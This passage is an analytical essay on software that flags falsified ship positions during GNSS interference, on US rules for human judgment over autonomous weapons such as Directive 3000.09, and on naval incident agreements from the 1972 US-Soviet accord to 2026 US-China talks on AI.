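Allowing software to decline to classify a case has limits in a crisis. Suppose interference shifts the reported positions of 250 ships in a strait, and one other crew falsifies its position. Interference explains 250 of the 251 false positions, so the software could confidently attribute all of them to interference and miss the deceptive crew. Declining to classify any of the 251 would avoid that error but leave analysts with 251 cases to investigate. A single alert for the whole area would save them time, and they could use radar or patrols to check the ships that matter most.

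People also have to respond sensibly to an uncertain label. The *Gettysburg*'s systems had tagged the two American jets "unknown", but the crew judged them hostile.

Finally, developers can test detectors under simulated interference before relying on them. They could remove reports from real tracks to imitate jamming, or displace many ships together to imitate GNSS spoofing, and measure how the false alarm rate changes. The tests would also need to include deceptive ships, since a detector that ignored every strange track would raise no false alarms. The Plymouth group's experiments with false contacts are an example from research, but they covered only the area around one vessel, not a whole sea.

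Simulations can only include patterns someone has thought of. A test built around the circles seen in June 2025 would not have prepared a detector for the straight false tracks towards Hormuz that appeared in March 2026. Testing on real episodes that developers kept out of the training data would be more convincing, although nobody knows the true position of every ship in those records.

International standards for such testing are at an early stage. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) proposed that IMO develop a recommendation on performance standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment. The recommendation would cover AI built into that equipment, but not necessarily the software a coast guard uses on shore to flag suspicious ships.

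## Human control and agreements between navies

Several sets of rules each cover part of what happens between an automated alert and a shot. The law of naval warfare limits which ships a navy may attack, and rules of engagement set out when commanders may fire. The United States also has a policy on weapons that can select targets on their own.

The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a summary by legal and naval experts of the law of armed conflict at sea, isn't binding, but navies often consult it. Under the manual, anyone who plans or orders an attack must take all feasible steps to find out whether civilian objects are in the area. A navy may attack a neutral merchant ship for breaching a blockade only if it has reasonable grounds to believe the ship is doing so and if, after a warning, the ship clearly refuses to stop or resists. An AIS alert could help establish those grounds, but someone still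 has to find the ship and warn it.

Commanders acting in self-defence can have much less time. The standing American rules of engagement let them respond to a hostile act or a clear sign of hostile intent, after a warning if time and circumstances permit.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on, and as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

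The directive doesn't explain what "appropriate levels" are, as the Arms Control Association pointed out in 2023, and it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It does require realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Its list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

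A weapon that defends a crewed ship against very fast or massed attacks is exempt from the senior officials' approval if it targets only equipment, such as missiles, and an operator can stop it. These attacks leave a crew the least time to check whether a track is real. The rules on testing and human judgment still apply to the weapon.

The directive's 2023 text may already be out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that.

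Accounts from before the update disagree about whether the human judgment rule still applied. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" it. But Gallego (2026), an Arizona senator's June letter to the defense secretary, treats the directive as the department's core policy. The order to update the directive also suggests it was still in force. The January memo may have changed the Pentagon's priorities without amending the directive.

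### Software that only advises

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon system. It does not mention maritime surveillance software, so the first row of this table is an inference from those exclusions.

| System | Covered by the 2023 directive? | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Software on shore that flags suspicious ships | Probably not | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
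| Software in a warship's weapon system that suggests targets to an operator | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Weapon that searches for ships and attacks them by itself | Yes | Usually |

The directive could therefore apply to a detector when it is part of a ship's weapon system but not when an analyst uses it in an office. A commander might act on its alert in either case.

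This gap matters because several of the directive's rules would be useful for surveillance software. For example, before the military uses an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must confirm that someone will monitor changes in its data and surroundings that could make it fail. A detector trained on peacetime traffic needs the same kind of monitoring when interference starts, but the directive probably doesn't require it.

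CSIS argues that the Pentagon still applies its definition of an autonomous weapon system to the drone or munition, although the decision to strike increasingly happens in the software that directs these weapons. CSIS wants the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This broader definition would still exclude a detector that only sends alerts to an analyst.

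A House draft of the annual defence bill came closer. It would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An alert that sends a patrol to look at a tanker might not be covered, but a recommendation to disable the tanker clearly would be. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

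Senator Gallego also asked how the new directive would guard against risks from AI targeting recommendations. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how the Pentagon distinguishes advice from targeting.

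The directive also applies only to the Defense Department. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the United States had no government-wide policy for law enforcement or border control. The directive doesn't normally bind the US Coast Guard, which is usually part of the Department of Homeland Security, and it doesn't bind other countries' forces.

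### Approving and being able to refuse

A person who presses "approve" after every alert meets a formal requirement for human approval, but real control also requires enough time to check the alert, information that could show it is wrong, and the authority to reject it.

Analysts can lose time to review alerts even when the procedure stays the same. In the coast guard example, a crisis raised the number of daily alerts from 109 to 1,008. If five analysts each work an eight-hour shift, the time available per alert falls from 22 minutes to less than two and a half. A person still approves every alert, but no longer has time to request a satellite image or call a patrol boat about most of them. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, has warned of the same trend in targeting,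 with AI shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it.

A person with full authority can still make a terrible decision if the information is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos could have refused permission, but nothing he heard gave him a reason to. His sources may not have been independent, since soldiers who expect an attack can all misread the same movement.

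Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting machines make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. That exception shouldn't extend to a strait full of merchant ships, some of which report false positions.

Authority is harder to assess from written rules, because a junior officer may be allowed to object but expect punishment for delaying an urgent operation. Having several people present doesn't guarantee an effective check either, as the *Gettysburg* case showed. Automation bias makes refusal even harder, since an operator has to trust their doubts about a system that is usually right.

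The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring training in a weapon's limitations, clear feedback on its status and procedures for switching it off. It doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or require evidence from a second, independent source. Experts quoted by Small Wars Journal call terms such as "meaningful human control" open to interpretation, and one of them argues that the ambiguity suits those who deploy the weapons. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

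A navy could test human control more directly by inserting false alerts into exercises and measuring how often operators reject them. It would also have to measure how often they reject genuine alerts, because an operator who rejected every alert would pass the first test.

Stronger international rules might still not cover surveillance software. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), states were due to meet in Geneva in mid-November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The article is mainly about weapons that kill without human intervention, such as the drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier.

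### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

Rules about human control apply within a single military. Navies have also agreed on how their ships should behave towards each other, so that crews are less likely to mistake a routine manoeuvre for an attack.

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and some deliberately got in each other's way. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The two governments signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Its main provisions were:

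- Ships must follow the international collision rules and keep far enough apart to avoid a collision, including when one is watching the other.
- Ships must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships of the other side, and aircraft must not simulate attacks on them.
- Crews must not shine searchlights at the other side's bridges or launch objects towards its ships.
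- Each side should normally give three to five days' warning of actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The two sides must exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to the other side's non-military ships. Russia replaced the Soviet Union as a party to the agreement.

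The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies probably helped prevent serious incidents. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), found that they became less frequent after 1972. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets operated close together in the Mediterranean without exchanging fire. But relations between the two governments had also improved by 1972, and neither wanted a war, so the agreement was not the only reason.

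The agreement also had limits. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped the USS *Yorktown* and USS *Caron* in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The agreement covered the high seas and couldn't settle a dispute over who had the right to be there. In April 2016, when Russia and the United States were both still parties to the agreement, Russian jets flew very close to the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, in what American officials called a simulated attack.

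### The 2014 code for unplanned encounters

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) covers more navies but is weaker because it isn't legally binding. The 21 members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, approved it in Qingdao, China, in April 2014. It provides common radio procedures, short coded signals and guidance on safe distances for naval ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly. It also advises commanders to avoid actions that others could misinterpret, including aiming weapons or fire-control radar (which guides weapons to a target) at another ship or aircraft.

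The evidence that it works is mixed. American naval leaders have described most encounters with Chinese warships as professional, but in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. As in the Black Sea 30 years earlier, the two sides disagreed about whether the American ship should have been there. Shared signals can prevent misunderstandings, but a captain can still deliberately try to force another ship away.

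A dispute between Japan and South Korea is more relevant to false data. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming fire-control radar at one of its patrol aircraft. South Korea denied it, and each government published material to support its account. Both countries are American allies and had recordings of the encounter, but they never agreed on what the radar had done. In June 2024 they agreed to follow the code to prevent a repetition.

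### Do these agreements cover false tracks?

Neither agreement mentions AIS falsification. The 1972 agreement is older than AIS, and both mainly regulate the behaviour of real ships and aircraft. A false AIS track towards a naval base isn't a simulated attack under either agreement, because nobody has aimed a weapon.

Some provisions could still help. The 1972 agreement can reasonably be read as requiring advance warning of GNSS interference on the high seas, because such interference could endanger shipping. The United States and Russia could also use its annual meetings to discuss false warship tracks like those of 2021. Under the 2014 code, a crew that sees a strange track can call the ship by radio using a procedure the other crew should recognise. Silence would be weak evidence that the ship does not exist, because a real crew may also choose not to answer.

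The later Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities (1989), between the United States and the Soviet Union, comes closer. It prohibits interfering with the other side's command and control networks in ways that could harm its personnel or damage its equipment. This might cover some jamming or GNSS spoofing of warships, depending on the system affected. It would be much harder to apply to a false report fed into a commercial tracking website.

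The United States and Iran don't appear to have a comparable naval agreement, and Iran isn't a member of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium. American officials considered proposing a military hotline in 2011, but Iranian commanders publicly rejected the idea. The two countries have had no diplomatic relations since 1980, and Switzerland has long represented American interests in Tehran. Warship crews can talk to each other on ordinary marine radio, but that isn't an agreed procedure for resolving a misunderstanding between governments.

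Personal contacts have sometimes filled the gap. While Iran held the ten American sailors in January 2016, Secretary of State John Kerry called Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, several times. They knew each other well from the nuclear negotiations. Their successors may not have such a relationship, and a false track could leave them only minutes to respond.

### The US-China steps of 2026

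After a summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The channel could be useful if, for example, one side's software mistook a group of fishing boats for a naval force. It is unclear from the announcement whether the channel would cover false ship tracks or whether a naval commander could use it quickly.

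In November the two presidents met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026). Without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" means approving a strike, supervising a weapon or only setting its instructions.

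After a meeting in November 2024, the White House published a statement that the two countries' leaders had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the commitment covers far more decisions, but either government could much more easily deny that it promised anything.

### Can such rules slow a crisis?

The case for these rules is that they give people time to check an alert and a reason to do so. Requiring a warning to the ship, or having someone confirm the alert with another sensor, addresses the danger that crews in a strait will act before they have checked. Agreements between navies also make unusual behaviour easier to interpret. If both sides normally avoid pointing weapons at each other, a commander can treat ordinary close surveillance as routine. The agreements also give a government someone to call when it receives a worrying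 report.

Critics can reply that such rules are least likely to hold between governments that trust each other least. A government that expects an attack may see a required pause as a chance for its enemy to strike first, and it may not believe what it hears on a hotline. The United States and Iran, which arguably need a channel more than most, don't appear to have a dedicated one. The 1972 agreement is a partial counterexample, since it was between armed rivals who distrusted each other. But both wanted to avoid accidents, and each could usually see which navy had caused one.

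Anonymous deceivers are a harder problem because nobody can hold an unknown person, such as whoever invented the *Khat Shekan*, to an agreement. A channel could still let a government quickly deny that a ship was its own and offer evidence, like the webcam footage from Odesa that showed the *Defender* was in port. It would help less if the government accused of sending the ship benefited from the confusion and preferred not to answer.
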